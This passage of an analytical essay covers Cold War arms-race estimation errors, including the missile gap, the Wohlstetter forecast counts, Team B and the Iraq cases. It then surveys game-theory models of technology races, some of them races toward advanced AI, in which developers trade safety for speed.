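McNamara also explained why waiting was safe. The United States was expanding its factories to make more than 60 Minutemen a month, and new missiles would take about 26 months to order and install. He was confident that if the Soviet Union built more than expected, American intelligence would find out in time to respond. His reasoning was also a good argument for ordering fewer missiles than he recommended.

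In the *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, Kennedy's other advisers told him that most of them thought the proposed forces exceeded what military needs alone could justify, especially given the latest intelligence. They asked whether 29 Polaris submarines, which could threaten about 150 Soviet cities, might be enough instead of 41. They also wondered whether the build-up would lead the Soviet Union to build more than it otherwise would, but thought this too hard to judge with confidence. They expected trouble with the American public, which seemed to believe that security required ever more missiles.

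Rivalry between the services explains why the requests were so high. For the 1963 budget, the Air Force asked for 600 more Minutemen and no Polaris missiles. The Navy asked for 160 Polaris missiles and thought at most 100 Minutemen were needed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed on a common request for 300 Minutemen and 128 Polaris missiles, more of each than McNamara wanted.

Kaplan thinks the final number of Minutemen came from bargaining. By his account the White House wanted 600, the Joint Chiefs 2,000 and Strategic Air Command 10,000. When Kennedy asked why he had chosen 1,000, McNamara answered that he could not get the Chiefs to go any lower. McNamara was cancelling bombers and other programs at the time, and may have accepted a large missile force in exchange for the generals' cooperation. Kaplan was speaking fifty years later, and the 1961 memorandum contains only strategic reasons.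 But officials rarely record such deals, and McNamara's written reasons would support a smaller force almost as well.

The buildup also had momentum, because the government had already ordered 600 Minutemen by the time the advisers wrote. The decision in late 1961 was therefore about how many to add. Lemnitzer (1961), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told McNamara in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, August 7* that it was important to keep a production base from which the force could expand quickly.

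Some officials may have wanted superiority for its own sake. The American Prospect (1994) published the record of a July 1961 meeting at which senior officers presented Kennedy with plans for a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. In the magazine's interpretation, some Air Force and CIA leaders expected the American lead in missiles to be large enough for a successful first strike in late 1963. In September 1961 McNamara rejected this aim as costly, almost certainly infeasible, and likely to provoke an arms race. But he told Kennedy that, if the most likely estimates were right, the force he proposed would leave the United States substantially superior even after a Soviet attack. Soviet planners could hardly be sure that such a force was only for defence.

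Of these explanations, fear best explains the 600 missiles already on order, while bargaining and momentum best explain those added later. The correction slowed the program but did not reverse it. McNamara cut the Air Force's request for 1963 from 600 missiles to 100 and planned to halve annual spending on strategic forces by 1967.

Kennedy seems to have wanted to go further. In February 1963 he asked for a study of how the missile gap had come about, and he kept asking until he got one that May. Naftali suspects that he wanted to use it to argue for buying fewer Minutemen. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, written after Kennedy's death, reports that McNamara had just cut the number planned for 1969 from 1,300 to 1,200. The force settled at 1,000 missiles, but the Air Force later put three warheads on each of 550 of them, so by Kaplan's count it ended up with over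 2,000 warheads.

### Risks taken to save time

The Gaither panel wrote that the government could build up missiles much faster "if one is prepared to take some risk now". It wanted the first Atlas missiles on duty before there were launch sites that could withstand a nearby explosion. The Atlas also used liquid oxygen, which crews had to load shortly before launch. Missiles that are easy to destroy and slow to launch are most useful to the side that fires first, so having more of them would do little to deter an attack. McNamara later wrote that even a three-to-one lead in ICBMs would be inadequate if the missiles were unprotected and close together.

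The panel also accepted the risk of rapidly deploying intermediate-range missiles in allied countries. These missiles too burned liquid fuel, and some, called Jupiters, went to Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union.

Most urgently, the panel wanted perhaps 500 bombers to be able to take off, with their weapons aboard, in the time a warning would allow. From August 1961 about half of the 1,700 American bombers were on 15-minute alert. This made a surprise attack much less tempting, and it also protected against the bombers that the Soviets did have. But crews had to live alongside loaded nuclear weapons, and a president who received a warning would have had only minutes to decide whether it was real. McNamara saw part of this problem. He wrote that because the bombers could survive only by taking off, commanders would have to commit them very early in a war.

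### Gilpatric's speech

By the autumn of 1961 Kennedy knew that Khrushchev was bluffing and had to decide whether to tell him so. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, said in a public speech that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. Ellsberg had influenced the speech.

*Are you really in a race?* argues that the speech did serious harm. Four days earlier, Khrushchev had withdrawn his Berlin ultimatum, which demanded that the United States negotiate a peace treaty with East Germany by the end of the year. Soviet leaders were still meeting at a Communist Party congress when Gilpatric spoke, and they took the speech as Kennedy's reply and a deliberate humiliation. The post describes two nuclear tests as the immediate Soviet response, one of which, on 30 October, was the largest in history.

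The speech could not have caused the largest test. Khrushchev had already told the congress on 17 October, in the address in which he withdrew the ultimatum, that the Soviet Union would explode a 50-megaton bomb at the end of the month. He had also resumed nuclear testing at the start of September. The speech may have made him gladder to have the bomb.

The connection with Cuba is more plausible. Naftali says Khrushchev's security policy in 1961 depended on the Americans not discovering how few missiles he had. Soviet records show that after they found out, he told his colleagues the Americans would now use their strength to extract concessions, as he had tried to do. He decided to frighten them by applying pressure around the world. Naftali believes this led to the missile crisis of October 1962, after the Soviet Union had placed shorter-range missiles in Cuba.

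Naftali does not claim to know whether Khrushchev would have acted differently without Gilpatric's speech, and thinks Khrushchev had several reasons for what he did in 1962. The American lead was growing every month as new missiles arrived, and it would have worried him even if nobody had announced it. The speech also humiliated him publicly, and it is hard to separate the effect of that humiliation from the effect of the missiles.

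The administration could have told Khrushchev privately. Robert Kennedy, the President's brother, had a secret channel to him, but Naftali found no record of anyone suggesting using it for this. Prados thinks a private approach might have worked if it had come with an offer on arms control. But earlier that year, Kennedy had used the channel to offer a better deal on a nuclear test ban than he was proposing in public, and Khrushchev turned it down because he wanted a settlement on Berlin. A private message would still have carried little risk for Kennedy, and it would have let Khrushchev back down out of public view.

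A year later, Kennedy did use a private offer to help end the missile crisis. He agreed to remove the Jupiters from Turkey, over the objections of most of his advisers, and Khrushchev quickly accepted.

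## How often rivals were overestimated or underestimated

The German bomb and the missile gap became famous because the fears behind them were false. Historians seldom name forecasts that came true, so a list of well-known false alarms would look much the same whether governments overestimated their rivals nine times in ten or one time in ten. Belfield admitted that his two cases could not settle how often governments do this, and that critics could accuse him of selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome he wanted to explain.

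The cases are enough to support Belfield's advice to check that there is a race, since checking takes little effort and is worth doing even if most fears of a rival prove justified. They are not enough to justify presuming that such fears are false. Belfield saw some reasons to expect overestimates, including fear, caution and the money that military organizations gain from a threat, but he thought the question still needed research.

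### The Soviet bomb and Sputnik

The best-known underestimate of a rival concerned the first Soviet atomic bomb. In mid-1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most likely date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one, and Belfield cites another estimate of a decade. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Belfield attributes its speed to espionage inside the Manhattan Project, so a forecaster who assumed that Soviet scientists had to solve every problem themselves would have predicted too late a date. Within a year of the test, the CIA was overestimating the Soviet arsenal, crediting it with 25 usable bombs.

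The first Soviet ICBM test, in August 1957, also came sooner than American officials had expected. Albert Wohlstetter's *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* says that they had realized this in secret earlier that year, before Sputnik made the error public. Garthoff, however, calls the estimates of 1954 to early 1957 fairly accurate. Both accounts can be right, because the early estimates put the first test too late but were nearly right in putting the first working force in 1960 or 1961. After Sputnik the agencies moved that date up to 1958 or 1959, which was less accurate.

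Garthoff's history of the 1950s describes many less famous errors, both overestimates and underestimates. American estimates of the Soviet armed forces in the early and middle 1950s stayed between 4 and 4.5 million men. The real number rose to nearly 6 million in 1952–53 and then fell to about 4 million, so the estimates went from too low to too high while hardly changing. The agencies still estimated more than 4.3 million in 1958. When Khrushchev gave a figure of 3.6 million in January 1960, they checked it and found it substantially correct.

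They also expected the Soviet medium bomber force to level off at about 700 aircraft by 1958, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size. Their forecast of 250 launchers for the missiles facing Europe was roughly right for 1961, but they expected the number to stay there, and it reached 709. Garthoff attributes these errors to mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival sees the world as one's own side does. American analysts cared most about weapons that could reach the United States and regarded Europe as a side theatre, but Soviet leaders had American nuclear forces nearby. Wohlstetter makes the same criticism and adds that by 1963 the shortfall in medium-range missiles roughly offset the excess in ICBMs. A forecast of only the total number of Soviet missiles might therefore have seemed quite accurate.

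### Wohlstetter's count

Wohlstetter tested the belief, which spread after the missile gap, that the United States regularly overestimated Soviet forces and was therefore racing against itself. He searched the Posture Statements, in which the Secretary of Defense explains his plans to Congress each year, for long-range forecasts of Soviet missile launchers and bombers made between 1962 and 1971. He found 51 that he could check by mid-1972. Eleven concerned ICBM launchers, 15 submarine missiles, 14 heavy bombers and 11 medium bombers. He left out short-term forecasts that amounted to counting launchers already under construction.

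He preferred these statements to the intelligence estimates because the Secretary gave precise numbers and used them to justify American programs. The Secretary had also said that his high figures exceeded the highest in the national estimates, so any tendency to exaggerate should have been easy to see.

Each forecast gave a low and a high figure. The low figure never exceeded the number the Soviet Union deployed. The middle of the range exceeded it twice, and the high figure nine times. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, counts 42 cases in which the Soviet force exceeded even the high figure. On average, the middle forecast was 67 per cent of the actual number for ICBMs, 74 per cent for submarine missiles, 77 per cent for medium bombers and 91 per cent for heavy bombers.

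These percentages make the forecasts look better than they were, because a forecast of a total includes weapons that already exist. Suppose a country has 800 missiles, analysts expect it to have 1,000 in a few years, and it ends up with 1,400. The forecast total is 71 per cent of the real one, but analysts expected 200 new missiles and there were 600. Wohlstetter compared increases in this way and found that the Soviet Union had added about three times as many ICBM launchers and about twice as many submarine missiles as the middle forecast.

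The classified national estimates also underestimated the Soviet ICBM force. According to Garthoff, the 1964 estimate forecast 400 to 700 launchers for mid-1970. The Air Force dissented with a higher forecast, as it usually did, but even that was only 600 to 900. The actual number was 1,371.

Analysts had reasoned that a few hundred protected missiles would deter an attack, so Soviet leaders would not want many more. The 1964 estimate said they would not try to match the American total. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, since the United States also wanted mainly to deter attack and was building more than 1,000 ICBMs. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* gives a partial explanation. Many analysts thought the Soviet Union would like supremacy, but the board that drafted the estimates did not believe the Soviets could realistically hope for a decisive lead. A forecaster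 who thinks a rival will give up an unattainable goal may expect it to stop building sooner than it will.

New evidence did little to correct the forecasts. In January 1968 the Posture Statement reported that the number of Soviet launchers had grown from 340 to 720 in a year, and predicted that the growth would slow. Soviet builders sometimes paused because of the weather or because a better missile was coming, and American officials and journalists took the pauses as signs that the program was levelling off. Wohlstetter says that many people dismissed accurate reports of the build-up as the Pentagon's annual attempt to frighten Congress.

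The 51 forecasts are not independent tests, though. They came from two Secretaries of Defense, concerned one rival over one decade, and repeated much the same assumption about what that rival wanted. In one of the earliest, from February 1962, the Secretary forecast 350 to 650 ICBMs for mid-1967. Wohlstetter gives the actual number as 570, within that range, but Garthoff puts it at nearly 700, which would make even this forecast slightly low.

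### What the count left out

Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, two arms control specialists, replied to Wohlstetter in the journal Foreign Policy that he was attacking a straw man, because nobody who studied the subject believed that American estimates were always too high. They also objected that he had counted launchers and ignored what the missiles could do. In 1970 Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, warned that the Soviet Union might have MIRVs (several warheads on one missile that can each strike a different target) as early as mid-1971, but it was still testing them in 1974.

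The largest omission was missile defence. Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official who was broadly sympathetic to Wohlstetter, recalled estimates from the early 1960s that the Soviet Union would deploy about 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 it had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. Garthoff also reports forecasts of up to 7,000 launchers in the late 1960s. These overestimates mattered because the United States put MIRVs on its Minuteman and submarine missiles partly to overwhelm Soviet defences.

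Nitze did not think the forecasts had been foolish. In his account, Soviet engineers had designed one system to shoot down both aircraft and missiles, then dropped the second purpose because it would not work against the new American warheads. If so, the American response helped make the forecast wrong. A former special assistant to Eisenhower, writing in The New York Review of Books, is more critical. He describes officials suspecting one site after another, including a network that CIA experts gradually decided was only for use against aircraft. He also argues that Soviet forces had rarely exceeded the worst case in American estimates. That is wrong for the ICBM build-up of the 1960s, which he concedes American intelligence significantly underestimated for several years.

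Halperin and Stone also noticed that the government had declassified the launcher forecasts but not the parts of the same documents that dealt with other weapons. Wohlstetter's result therefore holds for the number of launchers and bombers, but it cannot show that the government underestimated the Soviet threat as a whole. That would require a way to weigh the missiles the government failed to predict against the interceptors it predicted but the Soviets never built, and nobody in the exchange proposed one.

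Wohlstetter also argued, independently of his count, that an overestimate need not lead to a build-up, because a threat that looks large enough can make a response seem pointless. McNamara had cited the size of the Soviet missile force as his reason for not building a full defence of American cities. Low estimates can also encourage spending. In the early 1950s the United States began large air defence programs partly because its planners assumed that they would not face ICBMs before the late 1960s.

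### The swing back in the 1970s

The low forecasts of the 1960s left officials worried about what else they had missed. In 1976 the CIA allowed outside critics, known as Team B, to write a rival estimate from the same secret evidence. Garthoff, who disliked the exercise, finds that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 of its new Backfire medium bombers by 1984, but it had 235. Team B also described an accelerating Soviet build-up when Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending.

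Team B also overestimated the accuracy of the newest Soviet ICBMs. This added to fears of a "window of vulnerability", a period in which the Soviet Union could destroy most American ICBMs in their silos. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) concludes that the United States seriously overestimated what the Soviet missiles could do and that the window never existed. By the time of Team B, satellites had made it easy to count silos, so the mistakes concerned accuracy and intentions, which satellite photographs did not show.

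### Iraq before 1991 and in 2002

American analysts made opposite errors about Iraq within twelve years. Before the Gulf War of 1991, they knew that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons but badly underestimated its work on them. After the war, inspectors found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods. One was electromagnetic separation, which the Manhattan Project had used and which Western experts had largely stopped looking for because more efficient methods existed.

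In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had revived its nuclear program, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. Much of the case rested on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for enriching uranium, but the Energy Department's specialists thought they were for rockets. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended the program in 1991 and not restarted it.

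The earlier failure helped cause the later one, because analysts knew that Iraq had once hidden a large program from them and so did not find a lack of evidence reassuring. A presidential commission later found that they had in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no active weapons programs. The Gaither panel had treated Soviet expansionism in much the same way. Saddam Hussein added to the suspicion by obstructing inspectors and leaving some doubt about his weapons, partly to deter Iran.

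### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks. The United States and the Soviet Union then both signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans them, but the Soviet Union went on to run the largest biological weapons program in history. *Are you really in a race?* attributes this at least partly to a mistake by Soviet officials, who believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed that they would cheat on the treaty.

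The belief was false, but it is hard to know how much it mattered, because a Soviet official who wanted the program for other reasons could have used a supposed American one as an excuse. The convention did not provide for inspections, so a government that had given up these weapons could do little to prove it to a suspicious rival.

Western governments largely missed the Soviet biological weapons program, while the Soviet Union feared a Western program that did not exist. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and many Western scientists accepted this explanation. Western intelligence learned how large the Soviet program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the program, defected to Britain in 1989.

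### Why estimates err in each direction

Hedging towards the worst case also protects the analyst, because people usually blame a missed threat more than an exaggerated one. Joseph Alsop, who said he had invented the phrase "missile gap", still defended such hedging in 1974. He claimed that about 30 per cent of the intelligence community still feared a gap in October 1960, and that doing nothing therefore meant accepting a 30 per cent chance of national destruction. He said the spending he had wanted was like fire insurance. But the share of analysts who hold a view is not the probability that it is true, and even a real gap would not have made a Soviet attack certain. Unlike fire insurance, missiles can also increase the danger they are meant to guard against, because they can frighten a rival.

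The former Eisenhower assistant goes further than the analysts, blaming pessimistic officials for treating the worst case as probable and then asking for weapons to meet it. Organizations that want a weapon have a particular reason to do this. The US Army, which was developing the Nike Zeus missile defence, cited Soviet tests in Central Asia as a reason to deploy it quickly. In 1969, Laird and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, pressed the CIA to raise its estimate of the Soviet threat to the Minuteman force.

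Enthusiasm for a technology may also lead officials to overestimate rivals, even when budgets play no part. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) describes how American officials repeatedly overrated their own weapons. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army told Congress that engineers had solved all the major problems of the successor to Nike Zeus. The United States opened one site for a later version in 1975 and closed it within months because of its cost and doubts that it would work against a large attack. Officials who believed that an American defence was nearly ready had little reason to doubt that a Soviet one was too.

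A rival's own behaviour can lead others to overestimate or underestimate it. Khrushchev, who had boasted about his missiles, said in 1961 that Soviet interceptors could "hit a fly in outer space". The Soviet biological program and Iraq's enrichment work, by contrast, had to be hidden. Since a government may hide strength or weakness, secrecy alone is little evidence of which it is hiding.

A country's own secrecy can keep a false alarm from being corrected, as Belfield warned. Wohlstetter found that secrecy had also let people go on believing that Americans always overestimated their rivals, because nobody outside the government could check a decade of forecasts against the results.

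Overcorrection can produce overestimates or underestimates. Wohlstetter thought a public failure encourages a swing to the opposite extreme, and American estimates of Soviet missiles fit this well. Surprise at the 1957 test came first, then the missile gap, then the low forecasts of the 1960s, and then the alarms of the 1970s. This pattern in one country's estimates of one rival could be chance, but Garthoff explicitly links the low forecasts to the later alarm.

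Halperin and Stone suggested another pattern, in which Americans were slow to believe that the Soviet Union could make an initial breakthrough, as with the atomic bomb and Sputnik. They then assumed too quickly that it would find mass production easy, and were surprised again when production, once begun, went on for so long. This fits the ICBM well and the atomic bomb in part. If it holds more widely, analysts should worry about underestimating a rival before it has shown it can build a weapon, and about overestimating it just afterward.

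### The cases together

The table lists the main cases so far in which an estimate was clearly too high or too low. "Too high" means the estimate gave the rival too much strength, too early a date or too aggressive a plan.

| Case | Estimate | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Possible in 1943 | No crash program | Too high |
| First Soviet atomic bomb | Most likely mid-1953 | August 1949 | Too low |
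| Soviet atomic stockpile, 1950 | 25 bombs | No ready stockpile | Too high |
| Soviet armed forces, 1952–53 | 4–4.5 million | Nearly 6 million | Too low |
| Soviet heavy bombers, about 1960 | 700–800 | About 150, plus 50 tankers | Too high |
| Soviet medium bombers | About 700 from 1958 | More than twice that by 1960 | Too low |
| First Soviet ICBM test | Later than 1957 | August 1957 | Too low |
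| Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | 140–200 (made in 1960) | 4 | Too high |
| Soviet missiles facing Europe | Steady at 250 launchers | 709 | Too low |
| Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 | Probably none | Deployed | Too low |
| Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1970 | 400–700 (made in 1964) | 1,371 | Too low |
| Soviet missile defence | Up to 7,000 launchers | Fewer than 100 | Too high |
| Soviet MIRVs | As early as 1971 | 1975 | Too high |
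| Soviet Backfire bombers, 1984 | 500 | 235 | Too high |
| Iraq's nuclear work before 1991 | Limited | Several enrichment projects | Too low |
| Iraq's nuclear work in 2002 | Revived | Ended in 1991 | Too high |
| American biological weapons, 1970s | Secret program (Soviet view) | Program closed | Too high |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1970s–80s | Much smaller than it was | Largest in history | Too low |

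Nine of the errors are too high and nine too low, which is enough to refute the claim that governments always overestimate their rivals. But the list can't show which error is more common. Critics of the arms race collected many of the high estimates, and Wohlstetter and others went looking for low ones. Fourteen of the eighteen are Western estimates of the Soviet Union, often by the same agencies using the same assumptions. The list is even weaker evidence about rivals and technologies unlike these.

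It also leaves out accurate forecasts, which were common when analysts could see what they were forecasting. Wohlstetter found that American estimates of launchers already under construction were on average 3 per cent too low for ICBMs and 2 per cent too high for submarine missiles. The large errors came when analysts had to guess about weapons that were not yet under construction or that they could not see.

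Even if analysts' estimates err high as often as low, governments that start crash programs will tend to find their rivals weaker than they thought. They start these programs when an estimate is alarming, and alarming estimates include a disproportionate share of overestimates. Belfield's two sprints fit this pattern, in which underestimates would mostly occur where a government had seen no reason to hurry.

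## What game theory says about believing a rival is close

Nobody can rerun the missile race with better estimates to see whether it would have gone more safely, but game theorists have studied simplified races in which developers can go faster by taking less care. Surprisingly, a disaster can be more likely in these races when each developer knows how close the other is.

### A race between two states

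*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues applied the model to dangerous military technologies in general and changed it so that luck can affect who wins.

In the version with two states, each starts with a capability x, which represents such things as its wealth and research base. Any value between 0 and μ is equally likely. Each state then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is x − s, so any increase in safety lowers its performance by the same amount. The winner builds the technology, which works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally.

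A state values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If its rival wins safely, the state gets 1 − η, where η is its enmity toward the rival. At η = 0 the state does not mind which side wins safely, and at η = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Compton, who said he would rather accept Nazi slavery than risk igniting the atmosphere, would have put η below 1 even for Germany.

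The remaining quantity is decisiveness, m, which measures how much a lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. A state that leads by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)). At m = 0, each state has an even chance whatever the lead. A lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time at m = 6 and about 88 per cent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

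### When both states know the gap

Suppose the race is fully decisive and both states know that the leader is ahead in capability by Δ. To overtake, the laggard must set its safety level slightly more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety level is s, overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s. These are equal when s = Δ/η. If the leader chose a higher s, the laggard would overtake it, so the leader chooses Δ/η, or 1 if its lead is larger than η.

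The laggard chooses (1 − η)Δ/η, which makes its performance equal to the leader's. The leader wins the tie, but it would lose if it relaxed at all. The laggard's recklessness does no harm as long as the laggard loses, because only the winner builds anything.

With η = 0.9, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.67, and the chance of disaster is 33 per cent. If it is only 0.09 ahead, it chooses 0.10, and the chance is 90 per cent.

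### Why knowing more can raise the risk

If each state knows its own capability x but knows only that its rival's lies between 0 and μ, then in a fully decisive race each chooses a safety level of x/(1 + η), or 1 if that is smaller. Under this rule performance rises with capability at a rate of η/(1 + η), so a state that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε overtakes rivals whose capability is up to ε(1 + η)/η above its own. It meets such a rival with probability ε(1 + η)/(ημ). Each extra victory is worth ηs, so the expected gain is ε(1 + η)s/μ, which is εx/μ. The expected loss is the added risk ε multiplied by x/μ, the chance that the state would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal, so the state has no reason to change its safety level.

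The more capable state wins under this rule, and the winner's capability has a density of 2x/μ². If μ is at least 1 + η, the average risk is

∫ (1 − x/(1 + η)) · (2x/μ²) dx, from 0 to 1 + η, = (1 + η)²/(3μ²).

When both capabilities are public, the risk depends on the gap, which has a density of 2(μ − Δ)/μ². If μ is at least η, the average risk is

∫ (1 − Δ/η) · 2(μ − Δ)/μ² dΔ, from 0 to η, = η/μ − η²/(3μ²).

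With η = 0.9 and μ = 3, the risk is 3.61/27, or about 13 per cent, when capabilities are private, and 0.30 − 0.03, or 27 per cent, when they are public. Making capabilities public roughly doubles the risk here, even though the information is accurate.

This is because, with private information, a state takes risks only if its own capability is low. The winner is weak only when both states are weak, which quickly becomes rare as μ grows. With public information, even two strong states take risks if they find they are close. At μ = 10, the risk is about 1 per cent with private information and 9 per cent with public information.

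When μ is small, public information can be safer than private information, even in a fully decisive race. With η = 0.9, both carry a risk of about 49 per cent when μ is about 1.44, and private information is more dangerous below that value. Emery-Xu and colleagues also give a general condition for public information to be riskier, but it contains a cube where the two formulas above give a square. The corrected condition is μ > ((η + 1)² + η²)/(3η), and it applies only when μ is at least 1 + η.

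States are most careful when they don't know even their own capability. In a race between two such states, each chooses a safety level of μ/(2η), capped at 1, so in the example neither takes any risk. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this situation, because organizations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* also cover more than two teams. With η = 0.9 and μ = 3, they give these chances of disaster:

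| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% |
| Its own capability | 13% | 46% |
| Every team's capability | 27% | 51% |

Adding teams raises the risk in all three cases here, but it can lower it when μ is large and capabilities are private, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

### A leader that is wrong about its lead

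In all of these cases, a state may not know its rival's capability, but it knows the true range of possibilities and never mistakes a distant rival for a close one. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that overestimating a rival may lead a state to invest too much in performance, but they cite another paper for this claim and do not model it.

The formulas for a known gap can still illustrate the effect, although this use goes beyond both papers. Suppose the leader acts on the lead it believes it has, and the laggard plays its equilibrium strategy for the true lead. The table uses η = 0.9 and a fully decisive race.

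| True lead | Lead the leader believes in | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.07 | Leader | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 | Leader | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 or more | 1.00 | 0.07 | Laggard | 93% |
| 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 | Leader | 90% |
| 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.01 | Laggard | 99% |

A leader that is 0.6 ahead but thinks it is only 0.09 ahead cuts its safety from 0.67 to 0.10. This raises the chance of disaster from 33 to 90 per cent and gains the leader nothing, because it would have won anyway.

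Complacency is also dangerous. If the same leader thinks it is at least 0.9 ahead, it takes every precaution and loses to a laggard that has taken almost none. When the true lead is 0.09, complacency adds only 9 percentage points to the risk, because the race is already so dangerous.

The danger of complacency depends on what the laggard notices. If the laggard could see how careful the leader had become, it would not need to cut its own safety so far. Against the leader that is 0.6 ahead and takes every precaution, it could win with a safety level just under 0.4, for a risk of about 60 per cent. In the close race it could win at just under 0.58, for a risk of about 42 per cent, which is lower than if the leader had known the truth. When the leader overestimates its rival, the risk is the same whatever the laggard notices, because the leader still wins at a safety level of 0.10.

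### When a race is less decisive

All these examples assume that even the smallest advantage in performance guarantees a win. If luck matters more, a state gains less by giving up safety.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the paper, gives equations for a race with known capabilities at any level of decisiveness. For two states that know they are level, the equations reduce to a safety level of 2/(ηm), up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, both states take every precaution at m = 2, but choose a safety level of about 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.11 at m = 20. A leader that wrongly believed the race was level would choose the same safety levels, so its mistake would be harmless when decisiveness is low and very dangerous when it is high.

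Public information also has a benefit, because states that learn they are far apart have little reason to compete. As decisiveness falls, this benefit outweighs the harm that comes from close rivals finding each other out. States with private information respond more slowly, because a weak state never learns that it is out of the running and may still gamble. With η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information becomes the safer arrangement when m falls below about 6. The 2022 draft puts the chance of disaster at m = 4 at 36 per cent with private information and 31 per cent with public. At m = 7 the figures are 45 and 47 per cent. (The draft gives the enmity in this example as 0.2, but risks this high are impossible at that value, and its matching graph uses 0.9.)

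The effect of telling developers how close they are depends on how decisive the race is, which is hard to measure. The draft suggests that a race to build very advanced AI would be more decisive if progress came mostly from adding computing power to known methods, and less so if researchers still had to search among many uncertain ideas. Decisiveness may also rise during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive between 1939 and 1942, as scientists became more certain of what building one would require.

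In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to what the fully decisive model predicts. They take this as a sign that developers who know they are close will not gamble when progress is uncertain. This is weak evidence, since a company may also invest in safety to please customers, employees or regulators. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

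*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which verifying a rival's research slows the race during development but makes it less stable near the end, when one side might break out. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) predicts, based on Armstrong and colleagues' result, that uncertainty about the gap between rivals would make a moratorium on superintelligence stable in more situations, but its own model does not yet include that uncertainty.

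### Laggards that gamble and laggards that give up

In the models so far, each state chooses once and the race ends. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states compete over many periods and learn as they go. In each period a state can wait, deploy a well-understood version of the technology, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. A state that waits may come to understand the technology well enough to deploy it safely.

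In the model, if enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to win even by cutting corners, it holds back unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is within reach of the leader, it takes risks to win, and the leader may respond by taking more risks too. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up. The paper compares this to a footrace in which cheats may be caught. Runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind can win only by cheating.

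This seems to contradict the earlier result that, when everyone knows the gap, a level race is the most dangerous. The results probably differ because states in this model can wait and learn, so a level state may still win by being patient. This model better fits the experiment in which participants who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often. If the model is right, the most dangerous estimate is one that puts a bitter rival slightly ahead.

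In the same model, estimates of the technology's danger also matter. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 per cent, they become much more cautious. Making the technology somewhat safer can therefore raise the total risk, because states then use versions they would otherwise have left alone.

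### Beliefs about whether a rival would stop

A government can also be wrong about what its rival intends. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that would each prefer to stop developing a dangerous technology, but only if the other stops too. An exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 prompted the paper. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said there that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused.

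In their model, the risk of a disaster that ruins both firms grows as the more advanced firm goes further. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows the other will see it and follow. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, they may never stop, which makes a disaster certain eventually.

The model then lets each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, both firms race until disaster, even when each would gladly have stopped. This is the closest any of these models comes to Belfield's mistaken sprints. Disaster is certain because the model assumes that the danger of continuing never falls. If safety improved during the race, the outcome could be less bad.

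In this model, a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can therefore remove the chance of an early stop, and only much faster detection restores it.

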